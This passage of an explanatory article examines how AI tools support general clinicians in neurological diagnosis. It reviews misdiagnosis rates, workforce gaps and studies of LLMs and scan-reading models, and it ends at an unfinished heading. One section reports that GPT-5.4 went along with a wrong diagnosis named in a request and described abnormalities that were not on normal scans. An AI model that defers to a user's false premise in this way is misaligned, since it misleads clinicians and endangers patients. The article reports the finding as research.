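# AI support for clinicians in neurological diagnosis, and the role of the neurologist

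## How neurological diagnoses are made and where general clinicians lack knowledge

Neurology is the branch of medicine that deals with diseases of the brain, the spinal cord, the muscles, and the nerves that connect them. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in its *Global status report on neurology* (2025) that 3.4 billion people, 42% of the world's population, had such a disease in 2021, including migraine, stroke, epilepsy, dementia and nerve damage from diabetes. Most people take their first symptoms to a general clinician, meaning a doctor, nurse or other practitioner who diagnoses patients but is not a neurologist. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools now offer these clinicians help, some by reading scans and others by answering questions in ordinary language, but how much they can help depends on what the clinician lacks.

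### From symptom to diagnosis

Take a woman of 58 who tells her family doctor that her right foot has been numb for five months.

A neurologist would start with the history, which is the patient's own account and the questions that draw it out. The neurologist would ask whether the numbness came on overnight or over weeks, whether it has spread, and whether she has back pain, drinks alcohol, has had chemotherapy, or has relatives with the same complaint. The speed of onset matters a great deal because symptoms develop over minutes in a stroke, usually over days or weeks when a nerve is inflamed, and over months or years when a nerve slowly degenerates. The history shortens the list of likely causes before anyone examines the foot.

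The neurologist then examines the patient, testing strength muscle by muscle, tapping the tendons at the knee and ankle, and mapping the numb skin with a pin and a tuning fork. The aim at this stage is to find the damaged area, which neurologists call localising the lesion. A numb foot can result from damage anywhere between the skin of the foot and the brain, and each site produces its own pattern. If the top of the foot is numb and the patient cannot lift the foot but can still turn it inward with full strength, the likely site is a nerve at the outer side of the knee. If turning it inward is weak too, the nerve root, where the nerve leaves the spine, is more likely. Brisk reflexes, and a big toe that rises when the neurologist strokes the sole, point to the spinal cord or the brain.

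This woman's ankle reflexes are missing on both sides, and she cannot feel the tuning fork on her left foot either, although she had not complained about that foot. Damage on both sides that is worst at the ends of the longest nerves suggests a polyneuropathy, a disease of many peripheral nerves at once.

The neurologist draws up a differential diagnosis only at this point, listing the diseases that could explain the findings, usually in order of likelihood. For a slow polyneuropathy, the list includes diabetes, alcohol, a lack of vitamin B12, some cancer drugs and several inherited diseases. It also includes chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy, an immune attack on the insulation of the nerves, which is rare but often responds to treatment.

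The tests follow from the list. Blood tests check sugar and vitamin B12. In nerve conduction studies, an examiner stimulates a nerve with a small electric pulse and measures the response. A slow signal suggests damage to the nerve's insulation, and a small one suggests a loss of nerve fibres. An MRI scan of the lower back, the first test many people would think of, could well have misled everyone, because discs bulge in many healthy backs at 58 and a bulging disc would have seemed to explain the foot.

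Some diseases also take time to become recognizable. For Parkinson's disease, which slows movement and often causes a tremor, *Confirming Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* adds the patient's response to medication and reassessment over the years to history, examination and tests. In earlier work it cites, the diagnosis changed in 33% of patients over a median of 29 months.

### Who makes the diagnosis, and how long patients wait

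If the family doctor refers the woman, she will probably see a general neurologist, who has trained in the whole field but has no further training in her disease. (Some studies write "non-specialist neurologist".) Few patients go on to see a subspecialist, who works mainly on one group of diseases, such as those of the peripheral nerves. *Towards a Biologically Defined Diagnosis* cites a count of 685,116 people with Parkinson's disease on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. Only 9.1% of them saw a movement disorder specialist, the subspecialist for their disease, at least once in the year.

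In much of the world, patients are unlikely to see a neurologist. In a WHO survey, the 70 member states that supplied workforce numbers for 2022 had a median of 0.94 neurologists per 100,000 people. High-income countries averaged 5.63 (one for every 17,800 people), while low-income countries averaged 0.04 (one for every 2.5 million). Zambia, with about 21 million people, had only a few expatriate neurologists, all in the capital, until it opened a training programme in 2018. By 2024 the programme had produced 19 neurologists. Training general clinicians is faster, and 76% of the 102 countries in the survey reported some neurological training at the primary care level. The survey did not measure what those clinicians could do after the training.

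Patients wait to see neurologists in rich countries too. Among 114,034 Americans with commercial insurance, whose average age was 42, the average wait from a visit to a primary care or emergency clinician to the first neurology appointment was 50 days, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Study finds people wait an average of 50 days* (2026). Medicare patients, whose average age was 74, waited an average of 34 days after referral, but 18% waited more than 90 days, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *What Is the Average Wait Time to See a Neurologist?* (2025). The Medicare data are from 2018 and 2019, according to HealthDay's *Medicare Patients Wait Average of 34 Days to See Neurologist After Referral* (2025).

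Waits for several chronic diseases were longer than the Medicare average. People with back pain waited 30 days. Compared with them, people with epilepsy waited 10 days longer, people with Parkinson's disease nine days longer, and people with multiple sclerosis (MS) 29 days longer. In MS, the immune system damages the insulation of nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord.

Neither study found shorter waits in areas with more neurologists. John Ney of Yale, who co-wrote the 2026 study, pointed instead to the number of neurologists in particular subspecialties and to how clinics sort referrals. Both studies probably miss part of the problem, because the Medicare study left out people who never reached a neurologist, and the insurance claims used in the 2026 study do not show how urgent a patient's symptoms were.

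### How often the diagnosis is wrong

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly rules out. Researchers also apply both terms to clinicians. The base rate is how common the disease is among the patients being tested, and it varies widely with the setting. NEJM Clinician reports that of 347 people referred to London neurology clinics in 2024 for suspected MS, 21% had something else, most often migraine or a functional disorder (real symptoms caused by how the nervous system works, without structural damage that would explain them). Very few of the people who see a family doctor about a numb foot have MS. The same faint white spots on a brain scan are therefore much stronger evidence of MS in the London clinics than in the family doctor's office.

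Every study of diagnostic accuracy needs a reference diagnosis to count as correct. This may be the discharge diagnosis, an expert panel's diagnosis or the autopsy result.

The best summary for MS is a meta-analysis, *Misdiagnosis and underdiagnosis of multiple sclerosis* (Zürrer, Cannon and colleagues, 2024), which pooled six studies with 1,621 people and found that 15% had been wrongly diagnosed with MS. In four other pooled results, covering 728 people, clinicians had failed to recognise MS in 36%. When they missed it, the correct diagnosis came 17.3 months late on average. Rates in individual studies ranged from 5% to 41% for wrong diagnoses and from 3% to 58% for missed ones, so the pooled figures are a poor guide to any particular clinic.

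Patients can carry a wrong diagnosis for years. NeurologyLive's *Multiple Sclerosis Misdiagnosis Could Impact One-Fifth of Patients* describes 241 patients who arrived at two Los Angeles multiple sclerosis (MS) centres with an established MS diagnosis. The diagnosis was wrong for 17% of patients at one centre and 19% at the other, and those patients had carried it for about four years. *Multiple Sclerosis Misdiagnosis* (Gaitán and Correale, 2019) cites a study at four academic centres in which 70% of misdiagnosed patients had taken drugs for MS.

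Patients can describe delays that clinic records cannot show. Solomon, Weinstein and colleagues, in *Diagnostic delay and misdiagnosis of multiple sclerosis*, surveyed 428 members of a patient registry in late 2021. The median delay was 2.0 months and the mean was 22.8, so most people were diagnosed quickly and a minority waited for years. AJMC (2026) gives the same two figures and adds that roughly 40% recalled an initial misdiagnosis and 50.7% had had earlier symptoms that no clinician evaluated. Memory is unreliable over such periods, but if the last figure is even roughly right, a good part of the delay arises before any clinician, with or without AI, evaluates the symptoms.

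Researchers have directly compared general clinicians with specialists in diagnosing Parkinson's disease, though on small numbers. The scoping review *Parkinson's disease* found two British studies. One re-examined 402 people in South Wales who were taking Parkinson's medicines and found that only 53% had probable Parkinson's disease. Many of the others had essential tremor, a different and usually milder condition. The second study compared diagnoses with standard clinical criteria. Sensitivity was 73.5% for primary care doctors and 93.5% for specialists, while specificity was 79.1% for primary care doctors and 64.5% for specialists. The lower specificity does not establish that specialists over-diagnose, because the margins of error are wide and the two groups appear to have judged different patients. The evidence that general clinicians miss cases is stronger.

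General neurologists can also have difficulty identifying mild Parkinson's disease. In *Using sustained vowels to identify patients with mild Parkinson's disease*, a Chinese study mainly about voice recordings, neurologists who were not experts in movement disorders distinguished 41 patients from 41 healthy people with 87% accuracy, judged against specialists' diagnoses. Their accuracy fell to 68% with 20 mild cases and 20 healthy people. Diagnosis in a clinic is harder still, because neurologists there must mostly distinguish Parkinson's from other illnesses rather than from good health.

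The specialists who supply the reference diagnosis also make mistakes. Only an autopsy can confirm which Parkinsonian disorder a patient had, as *Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Nuclear Imaging of Parkinsonian Disorders* explains, and expert opinion is the substitute while the patient is alive. A meta-analysis cited in *Confirming Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* compared movement disorder specialists' diagnoses with pathology and found 80% accuracy on first assessment and 84% after follow-up. *Validating the Accuracy of Parkinson's Disease Clinical Diagnosis*, a case-control study of British brain donors over five decades, reported 91% accuracy, with 99% sensitivity and 86% specificity. Brain donors are an unusual group, and their doctors may have had years to correct an early error, so the lower figures are probably closer to the accuracy a new patient can expect. When a study scores a general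 clinician or an AI tool against a specialist's opinion, some of the errors it counts will therefore be the specialist's.

### Three gaps in knowledge

Misdiagnosis rates do not show why the clinician went wrong. The woman with the numb foot could go undiagnosed for three quite different reasons.

**The doctor may not know that the disease exists.** A family doctor who has treated many people with diabetes and slipped discs, but has never heard of chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy, will not consider it or know to look it up. The effect is much the same if the doctor knows of the disease but doesn't think of it. *Functional neurological disorder and multiple sclerosis* summarises a Portuguese review of 285 people with MS, in which 128 had first received a different diagnosis. For 30 of those 128, that diagnosis was functional or psychiatric.

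**She may be unable to elicit or read the sign.** An ankle reflex is easy to miss if the patient is tense or the hammer lands in the wrong place, and this patient's diagnosis depends on whether the reflex is present. Other signs take more technique. In Hoover's test for functional leg weakness, the examiner keeps a hand under the heel of the weak leg while the patient lifts the other leg against resistance. If the weak leg now presses down with normal force, its strength is intact. A clinician cannot learn what normal force feels like just by reading about the test.

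Examination findings can be unreliable even when the examiner is skilled. *Artificial intelligence (AI) for neurologists* (Au Yeung, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a systematic review of the examination for a damaged nerve root in the lower back, which is one possible cause of a numb foot. Testing sensation had a sensitivity and specificity of only 61% to 63%, and testing strength detected between 13% and 61% of cases. Neurologists rely on the pattern of several findings rather than any single one, but these figures show how much unreliable information a beginner has to interpret.

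**She may not know which test will settle the diagnosis.** The MRI scan of the back was one example. MS is another, well-documented one, because no single test proves the disease. At a 2016 meeting reported in The Hospitalist's *MS Misdiagnosis in the Era of McDonald Criteria*, University of Vermont neurologist Andrew Solomon said that relying too heavily on MRI abnormalities in patients with atypical symptoms may be a major cause of misdiagnosis. Certain antibody bands in the spinal fluid support an MS diagnosis but also occur in other inflammatory diseases. A normal result can be more informative. Practical Neurology's *Multiple Sclerosis Misdiagnosis* cites 143 patients who had neurological symptoms but a normal examination and brain MRI, none of whom later developed MS.

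### What each kind of tool can fill

AI tools for neurological diagnosis come in four main kinds, and a tool may fill one of these gaps but not the others.

Image readers are the most established AI tools for neurological diagnosis. In suspected stroke, commercial software checks a CT scan for bleeding or a blocked artery within seconds and alerts the stroke team. Au Yeung and colleagues describe this software as having high sensitivity but low specificity in ordinary hospitals, with many false alarms. Other programs measure MS lesions or search for subtle epilepsy-causing malformations that human readers often miss. Practical Neurology's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Neurology* warns that such models often perform unevenly across hospitals, because scanners, imaging protocols and patients differ. Image readers can help clinicians who are unable to read a scan, but they don't help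 when the clinician has ordered a scan of the wrong part of the body.

Software also marks discharges typical of epilepsy on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp. Similar software can help interpret nerve conduction studies. Here too, someone must first think of the test and place the electrodes properly.

Risk flags come from software that searches health records for patients who may have an undiagnosed disease. They can alert clinicians to unfamiliar diseases they would never have considered. At the London hospitals where Au Yeung and colleagues work, language software searched the records for patients in whom a neurologist had once suspected a genetic cause but not found it, so that the hospital could offer them gene sequencing. Au Yeung and colleagues nevertheless consider most published risk models badly trained, built on too little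 data and unlikely to work elsewhere. Records also have many gaps, and software can't learn from them that the woman's ankle reflexes were missing if nobody wrote it down.

Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, are AI systems that have learned from text and answer questions in ordinary language. They need only a description of the patient, not a scan, recording or stored record, to return a differential diagnosis and a list of suggested tests. This can help a clinician who does not know the disease or how to confirm it, but it does not improve the clinician's examination. If the family doctor taps the woman's ankles badly, thinks the reflexes are present, looks only at the right foot and types "numb right foot for five months, reflexes normal", the LLM may produce an excellent list of the causes of a single trapped nerve, which the woman does not have.

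## What information the AI receives and how accurate it is alone

An LLM could have asked the family doctor about the woman's left foot, but it could not have discovered that the reflexes reported as normal were absent. An accuracy figure for such a tool therefore means little unless the reader knows who collected the information and in what form the tool received it.

### From the patient to the typed case

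Information starts to get lost during the conversation. A patient will mention her foot because it bothers her, but she may not connect it to the chemotherapy she had three years ago. She will mention the chemotherapy only if the doctor asks, and the doctor will ask only if they know that some cancer drugs damage nerves.

The examination depends on the doctor's suspicions in the same way. A doctor is unlikely to put a tuning fork on a foot that feels fine unless they already suspect a disease affecting many nerves. The doctor then writes a note, usually in a hurry. "Neuro exam normal" may mean 20 minutes of careful testing or a glance at how the patient walked in, and neither a colleague nor a computer can tell which from the note. Someone then decides what to type into the tool. A doctor who suspects a slipped disc will probably put the back pain first, leave out the patient's drinking,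 and perhaps end with "disc?".

A neurologist might describe the same woman as a "58-year-old woman, five months of slowly progressive distal numbness, ankle reflexes absent on both sides, reduced vibration sense in both feet, no diabetes, no neurotoxic drugs." Anyone who knows some neurology will think of a polyneuropathy within seconds, because the neurologist has already localised the lesion and conveyed the result with the words "distal" and "on both sides". A correct answer to this version shows that an LLM can list the causes of a polyneuropathy, but not that it can help a doctor who couldn't have written the description.

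### Prepared cases and raw records

Many tests of LLMs in neurology give the model something like the neurologist's version of the case. *Specialized Large Language Model Outperforms Neurologists at Complex Diagnosis* (Barrit, Torcida and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 neurologists (eight board-certified and five senior residents) with a commercial system called Neura on five complex cases. Neura looked up relevant passages in a fixed library of five neurology textbooks, a medical manual and Wikipedia, then passed them with the case to an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Participants first read the initial findings and wrote a differential diagnosis, then received further results and chose a final diagnosis. Two senior neurologists marked the answers without knowing that a machine had taken part.

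Neura scored 86.17% of the available points and the neurologists 55.11%. The markers gave points for each well-justified disease on a list, added some for good unexpected ideas, and deducted some for implausible or risky ones, so these percentages don't show how many cases were solved. The gap was widest for the differential diagnosis, where Neura scored 85% and the neurologists 46.15%. For the final diagnosis, the scores were 88.24% and 70.93%. This is probably partly because the neurologists had to write the differential from memory, while Neura had its textbooks, and the neurologists could look things up only for the final diagnosis.

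In one case, the text given to participants already contained the results of much clinical work. A man of 55 with a long psychiatric history had developed involuntary movements. Participants learned that he could not suppress them, which somebody must have asked him to try. This finding is useful because people can usually suppress a tic for a while. Participants also learned the level of a muscle enzyme in his blood, the usual level, and that an MRI scan had shown shrinkage of the caudate nuclei, two structures deep in the brain that help to control movement. Later they received normal copper test results, which make Wilson's disease, a treatable disorder of copper metabolism, less likely. The correct answer was neuroacanthocytosis, a group of rare inherited diseases, which earned three points. Huntington's disease, which can look very similar, earned one.

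By the time a case is written up like this one, someone has already chosen most of the right tests. Few general clinicians would have ordered the muscle enzyme test for a man with odd movements.

There are two further reasons for caution. All five cases came from articles published in the journal *Neurology* between 2015 and 2021, so GPT-4 Turbo's training data may have included the cases and their solutions. Some of the study's authors are also affiliated with Sciense, the company that makes Neura.

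In another case, Neura gave the same wrong final answer as 11 of the 13 neurologists. The patient was a 65-year-old man with diabetes who had lost weight and had absent reflexes and worsening weakness, more on one side than the other. Neura listed the correct disease, neurosarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease that can attack the nerves), but its final answer was nerve damage caused by a hidden cancer.

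In *Large Language Models in Neurological Practice*, Maiorana, Marceglia and colleagues (2025) deliberately did almost nothing to prepare the patient records they gave the AI. They took the records of 28 patients admitted to a Milan hospital's neurology ward in July and August 2023, removed identifying details, and pasted the text into the free versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini without picking out the important findings. Some records were much fuller than others, and the researchers entered each new patient's record in the same conversation as the last, as might happen on a busy ward.

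The neurologists' first suspicion on admission matched the reference diagnosis, taken from the discharge letter, in 75% of cases, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 46% for Gemini. Some of the chatbots' errors could have done immediate harm. Gemini attributed one patient's stroke, which came from a blocked artery, to bleeding after a head injury. That diagnosis would rule out clot-dissolving drugs, because they can kill someone who is bleeding. In another patient, in their thirties, both chatbots diagnosed a vascular problem, while the neurologist had correctly recognised the kind of damage to nerve insulation that occurs in MS.

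The chatbots' advice on tests was also uneven. ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended the right basic set in 55% of cases. ChatGPT asked for too many tests in 17% of cases and Gemini in 25%. In nine of the 28 cases, ChatGPT needed another prompt to complete its answer.

Neither chatbot correctly diagnosed any of the seven patients whom the neurologists got wrong. One had a damaged radial nerve, which runs down the arm to the hand, but the neurologist, ChatGPT and Gemini all suspected a stroke or something like it. Perhaps the record lacked the one finding that distinguishes nerve damage from a stroke. The study can't confirm this, but three readers making the same mistake from the same record is a reason to suspect the record. The study classes two of the seven patients under "no diagnosis" even at discharge, which hardly ever happens in teaching cases because journals publish cases with a known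 diagnosis.

The difference between scores of 86% and roughly 50% doesn't measure the value of good preparation, because the studies also differed in other ways. ChatGPT-3.5 was a weaker model than GPT-4 Turbo, it was already old when the Milan group used it in September 2024, and OpenAI has long since replaced it. Neither chatbot had textbooks to consult. The five published cases were rare diseases, while the Milan ward mostly saw strokes, confusion and other common problems. One study awarded points for whole lists, while the other scored whether a single diagnosis was right.

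In Milan, the neurologists had met the patient, whereas in the other study they read a document during a video call and could not examine anyone.

The earlier literature has the same problem. Maiorana and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of LLMs in neurology and found that scores depended heavily on the question format. GPT-4 answered every multiple-choice question correctly in one study but got none right in another, which asked open questions about four real cases. They counted only two studies that gave an LLM real cases without detailed instructions on how to answer.

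### When doctors and the model read the same record

A comparison in which both sides read the same text is more informative, and the best recent one comes from outside neurology. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's model o1 with two senior doctors on the written records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and the doctors received each patient's record at three points in the stay, starting with triage, when staff first sort patients by urgency. Two other doctors rated the diagnoses and could hardly ever tell which came from the machine. The table shows how often o1 and each senior doctor found the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

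| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The patients and the reader are the same throughout each column, so the improvement comes from the added information. It raised o1's accuracy by about 14 percentage points and each doctor's by 20 or more. At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better of the two doctors, but by admission the difference was only two. By then the record presumably included some of the emergency doctor's own reasoning, in which case part of o1's later score is due to that doctor.

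The two doctors never saw the patients. This made the comparison with the model fair, but it also meant the doctors lacked much of the information they normally use, such as how distressed the patient looks or what the scan shows. Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested only text. The study therefore measures how well a model and a doctor can interpret a record that other staff have made. The family doctor seeing the patient with the numb foot has to make that record first.

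The study has other limits. The two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time. Emergency doctors often need to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient, rather than name the disease. The patients came from emergency and internal medicine, so the figures may not hold for neurology. On the other hand, newer models have replaced o1, and Brodeur and colleagues expect them to do at least as well.

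The same paper tested an early version, o1-preview, on polished cases. In 143 puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. It chose the right next test in 87.5% of the 136 cases where the question applied. That accuracy would help a doctor who doesn't know which test settles a diagnosis, if the findings in the case are as complete as the journal's.

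Brodeur and colleagues tested whether the model had memorised the answers. It was 79.8% accurate on cases from before the end of its training data and 73.5% accurate on later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its median score was 97% on six older cases that had never been made public. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain much of its success. The researchers were more worried that clinicians select and "clean up" the cases in such tests, which may overstate how well a model would do with the untidy records of ordinary practice.

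Two smaller results from the paper matter for general clinicians. In 20 teaching cases, o1-preview and doctors were compared on whether their first lists included the diseases that a doctor must not miss, and the model was not significantly better. In five primary care cases, the model estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test, which requires accounting for the base rate. It performed about as well as the older GPT-4, while the estimates of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants varied far more widely.

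### Scans and their labels

Software that reads images can receive a scan straight from the scanner, without anyone having to describe it. The largest test in neurology was of Prima, a University of Michigan model trained on more than 220,000 brain MRI examinations and the radiologists' reports on them. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* (2026) reports that Prima's mean area under the curve (AUC) across 52 diagnoses was 92.0% on 29,431 further examinations, a full year's worth from one health system.

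The AUC is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen scan from a patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan from a patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%, and a perfect tool would reach 100%. In an earlier version of the paper, Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025) report AUCs from 78.3% for arachnoid cysts, which are usually harmless pockets of fluid, to 99.7% for high-grade gliomas, which are fast-growing brain tumours.

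An AUC of 92% does not mean that 92% of the answers are right. A tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% each could have an AUC of about 92%. If 10 people in 1,000 have the disease, that tool will find eight or nine of them and raise about 150 false alarms among the rest. Lyu and colleagues mention that expert neuroradiologists reach an accuracy of over 94%, but accuracy is the share of right answers, so it can't be compared with Prima's AUC.

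The test included every patient who had a brain MRI that year, which is a strength. However, Prima ran offline, so no clinician acted on its output.

Prima did slightly better when it also received the patient's history and the reason for the scan, with an AUC of 92.1% instead of 90.1%. GPT-4 extracted the reference diagnoses from the radiologists' reports, with an accuracy of about 94%. Nearly all of them were therefore things a radiologist can see on a scan, so the scan was bound to supply most of the answer. Neurologists also diagnose migraine, which isn't visible on a scan, and polyneuropathy, which affects nerves outside the scanned area, so the small gain doesn't mean that the history adds little to a neurological diagnosis.

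Prima could shorten the wait for a report because it produces a reading in less than three seconds. Patients from sparsely populated areas were two to five times as likely as city patients to wait a week for a radiologist's reading.

StateViewer, a tool from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, addresses the narrower question of which type of dementia a patient has. It reads a type of PET scan that shows how much glucose each part of the brain is using. According to Mayo Clinic, the software compares the scan with those of people whose dementia diagnosis doctors have confirmed. The developers trained and tested it on more than 3,600 scans, according to AARP, the US organisation for older people. A review, *The Evolving Role of FDG–PET in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, reports that the tool distinguishes nine types of dementia with high accuracy from the scan alone. StateViewer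 offers up to three possible diagnoses, depending on how strictly the user sets it.

Relying on the scan alone is a drawback in dementia because the same disease can produce different scans. David Jones, who leads the work on StateViewer, told AARP that the tool analyzes brain function closely tied to symptoms, so it treats dementias with different symptoms as different forms. Alzheimer's disease usually begins with memory loss, but in some people it begins with trouble seeing or speaking, and their scans reflect that difference.

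The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia is a harder problem, according to the review. It changes a person's conduct and personality, and doctors easily confuse it with psychiatric illness. A normal PET scan helps rule out the dementia, but an abnormal one does not rule out psychiatric illness, and false positives are common. In such cases a clinician has to go back to the patient's history.

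### When the request contains a wrong diagnosis

Newer image readers accept questions in ordinary language, which brings the clinician's assumptions back into the input. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, tested how much harm those assumptions can do. Their model, Neuro-VL, also comes from Michigan and learned from nearly a million brain scans. Sidharthan (2026), in *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans*, had noted that NeuroVFM, an earlier model from the same group, needed broader testing in other health systems. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this by adding 24 public datasets from 21 countries to the hospital's scans.

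Neuro-VL scored an average of 15.9 percentage points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on nearly 32,000 questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like and what disease it suggested. The researchers derived the questions from radiologists' reports and expert labels. Much of the test was multiple choice, which is easier than answering an open question in a clinic.

The researchers then tested whether naming a wrong diagnosis in the request would mislead the models. They used 246 scans that showed either a glioma or an infarct (brain tissue that has died because its blood supply failed). When the request named the right diagnosis, GPT-5.4 interpreted 99.6% of the scans correctly. When it named a wrong one, GPT-5.4 interpreted only 44.5% of the same scans correctly. Neuro-VL's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%.

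The wording of the question also affected results on normal scans. With a neutral question, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a significant abnormality in 87.7% of 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal. This fell to 64.1% when the question assumed that something was wrong, and to 51.4% when it also included a location. Neuro-VL stayed above 95% with all three types of question.

Misleading background can also reduce the AI's accuracy, even when the clinician doesn't state a diagnosis. In a further test, the researchers added only background, such as symptoms or the supposed result of an earlier scan, and then asked a neutral question. With misleading background, GPT-5.4 got between 70.3% and 86.2% of the diagnoses right, which was better than when the prompt included a wrong diagnosis. Given a history of fever and neurological symptoms, it described something like a pocket of pus on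 a normal MRI scan. In another case, it reinterpreted an infarct as a growing mass because the history included worsening symptoms and a new seizure.

The comparison favours Neuro-VL somewhat, because its developers designed the test and had trained Neuro-VL, but not GPT-5.4, on examples where the right response was to correct a false assumption. The test also covered only gliomas and infarcts, two of the many things that can appear on a brain scan. But neither limitation explains the fall from 99.6% to 44.5%, which happened within one model, on one set of scans, when only the named diagnosis changed.

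This finding is a problem for using AI to make up for missing knowledge, because a doctor who has never heard of the right disease is also the most likely to enter a wrong one. Leaving the suspected diagnosis out of the request is easy and, on these figures, worthwhile. The symptoms and findings are harder to leave out, because an LLM that has no scan to read has no other information to work from.

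## How chronic neurological disease varies between patients and over time

Even a complete and accurate description of a patient covers only the day it was written. Many neurological diseases last for decades, and a patient who looks nearly well in the morning may struggle to stand by lunchtime. Two people with the same diagnosis can also have very little in common. A clinician therefore has to consider what is normal for the individual patient as well as for most people. A tool trained on thousands of other patients can't determine what is normal for this one without the patient's earlier results.

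### Four sources of variation

Multiple sclerosis (MS) takes very different courses in different people. *A 30‐Year Clinical and Magnetic Resonance Imaging Observational Study of Multiple Sclerosis* (Chung, Altmann and colleagues, 2019) followed people who had come to two London hospitals between 1984 and 1987 with a first episode of symptoms, such as an inflamed optic nerve. Thirty years later, the researchers had disability scores for 77 people who had developed MS, counting death from MS as the worst score. Of these, 42% could still walk without difficulty, and none had retired early for medical reasons. Another 34% had become substantially disabled by secondary progressive MS, in which disability steadily worsens. MS had contributed to the deaths of 20%.

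Few of these people ever took a drug that slows the disease, so patients diagnosed today should do better on average. The disability score at the first episode did not predict which group a person would end up in, and disability in the groups only began to diverge visibly at about five years. Early scans were a better guide, as lesions at the base of the brain raised the risk of the progressive form.

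In Parkinson's disease, much of the variation happens within a day. The main drug, levodopa, relieves slowness and stiffness, but as the disease advances, each dose tends to wear off before the next is due. Neurologists call the periods when symptoms return OFF time. According to *Heterogeneous Patterns of Wearing-Off in Parkinson's Disease*, wearing-off affects 40–50% of patients within five years of starting levodopa and more than 70% after ten. A neurologist who examines a patient an hour after a dose may therefore find little wrong, even if the same patient can hardly get out of a chair three hours later.

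Clinicians often notice these fluctuations late. *Early start of opicapone in Parkinson's disease*, a pooled analysis of drug trials, looked at patients whose fluctuations had begun only recently according to their medical records. They were already spending about six hours a day OFF, which suggests that the fluctuations had started before they were recorded, although trial patients may not be typical.

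Epilepsy is harder to observe because seizures come irregularly and usually when no clinician is there, so doctors rely on the patient's diary. In *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, ten adults with treatment-resistant epilepsy lived with an EEG recorder under the skin for a median of 438 days. The recorders captured 754 seizures, 52% of which were missing from the diaries. The diaries also contained 140 reports that the researchers could not match to a seizure on the EEG. Most of these reports described seizures in which the patient had stayed aware, and some of those may have been real seizures that the recorder missed.

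Agreement between diary and recorder, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.06 in one patient to 0.97 in another. A correction that is right for the group, such as doubling the number in the diary, would be badly wrong for both of these patients.

Even an accurate seizure count can mislead. *The Road Not Taken* describes a patient who has four seizures a month, starts a new drug and then has six. The drug seems to have failed, but the patient might have had eight without it. In the regulatory trials of epilepsy drugs it cites, 19% to 50% of patients on placebo had more seizures than before. Since a placebo does not cause seizures, most of this apparent worsening was presumably natural variation.

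A person with dementia can also have several brain diseases at once. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropathologic Profiles and Associated Cognitive Trajectories in Community-Living Older Adults*, examined the brains of 1,633 people who died at an average age of 90. They found more than one kind of damage in 81.8%, in 280 combinations. The most common combination, Alzheimer's disease with amyloid protein in the walls of the blood vessels, occurred in only 57 people. Nearly all participants were White. But Dugger, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropathology in a diverse cohort of oldest‐old*, also found a great deal of mixed damage among 124 people who died after the age of 90, about half of whom were White.

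People with brain damage at autopsy were not always ill in life, and about a third of those Yu and colleagues studied had no cognitive impairment when they died. Even so, a tool that returns a single cause of dementia will often give an incomplete answer in the very old, and the omission can be dangerous. For example, drugs that remove amyloid from the brain can cause bleeding, and the tool could miss amyloid in the vessel walls, which raises that risk.

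### A patient's score against the population and against her own past

A model trained on many patients learns which findings go with which diagnosis on average. If it gives a patient an 80% probability of a disease, and its probabilities are reliable, about 80 in 100 people with the same recorded findings have the disease. Those 100 people may differ in ways that nobody recorded. For example, one may have had the same findings all her life, while another was well a year ago.

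An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a memory test has a population mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean). A retired teacher used to score 68 and now scores 56.

Her score is 0.6 standard deviations above the population mean, better than about 73% of people if scores follow a normal distribution. Today's score alone is no reason for a tool to flag her.

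Her score can also be compared with her within-person baseline, meaning her own earlier measurements. That baseline is 68, and she has fallen 12 points. Some of that fall could be chance, because a person's score varies from one test to the next. If repeated scores in one healthy person have a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, because both scores contain this variation. A fall of 12 points is therefore about 2.8 standard deviations. Roughly one in 400 people whose memory had not changed would show a fall that large by chance.

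A man whose score has always been 38, and is 38 today, scores lower than about 88% of the population. A tool that compares him only with other people may just as easily make the opposite mistake and flag him as impaired, although nothing about him has changed.

More earlier scores make the comparison more precise. If 68 was the average of four earlier tests rather than a single result, chance has less effect on the baseline, and the same fall comes to about 3.6 standard deviations. But if her doctor picked the best score in her file, the fall is partly an artefact of that choice. People also tend to improve on a test when they repeat it, which can hide a real decline.

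The calculation also does not show the cause. The teacher may have early Alzheimer's disease or depression, or she may have started taking a sleeping tablet last month.

### Who holds the baseline

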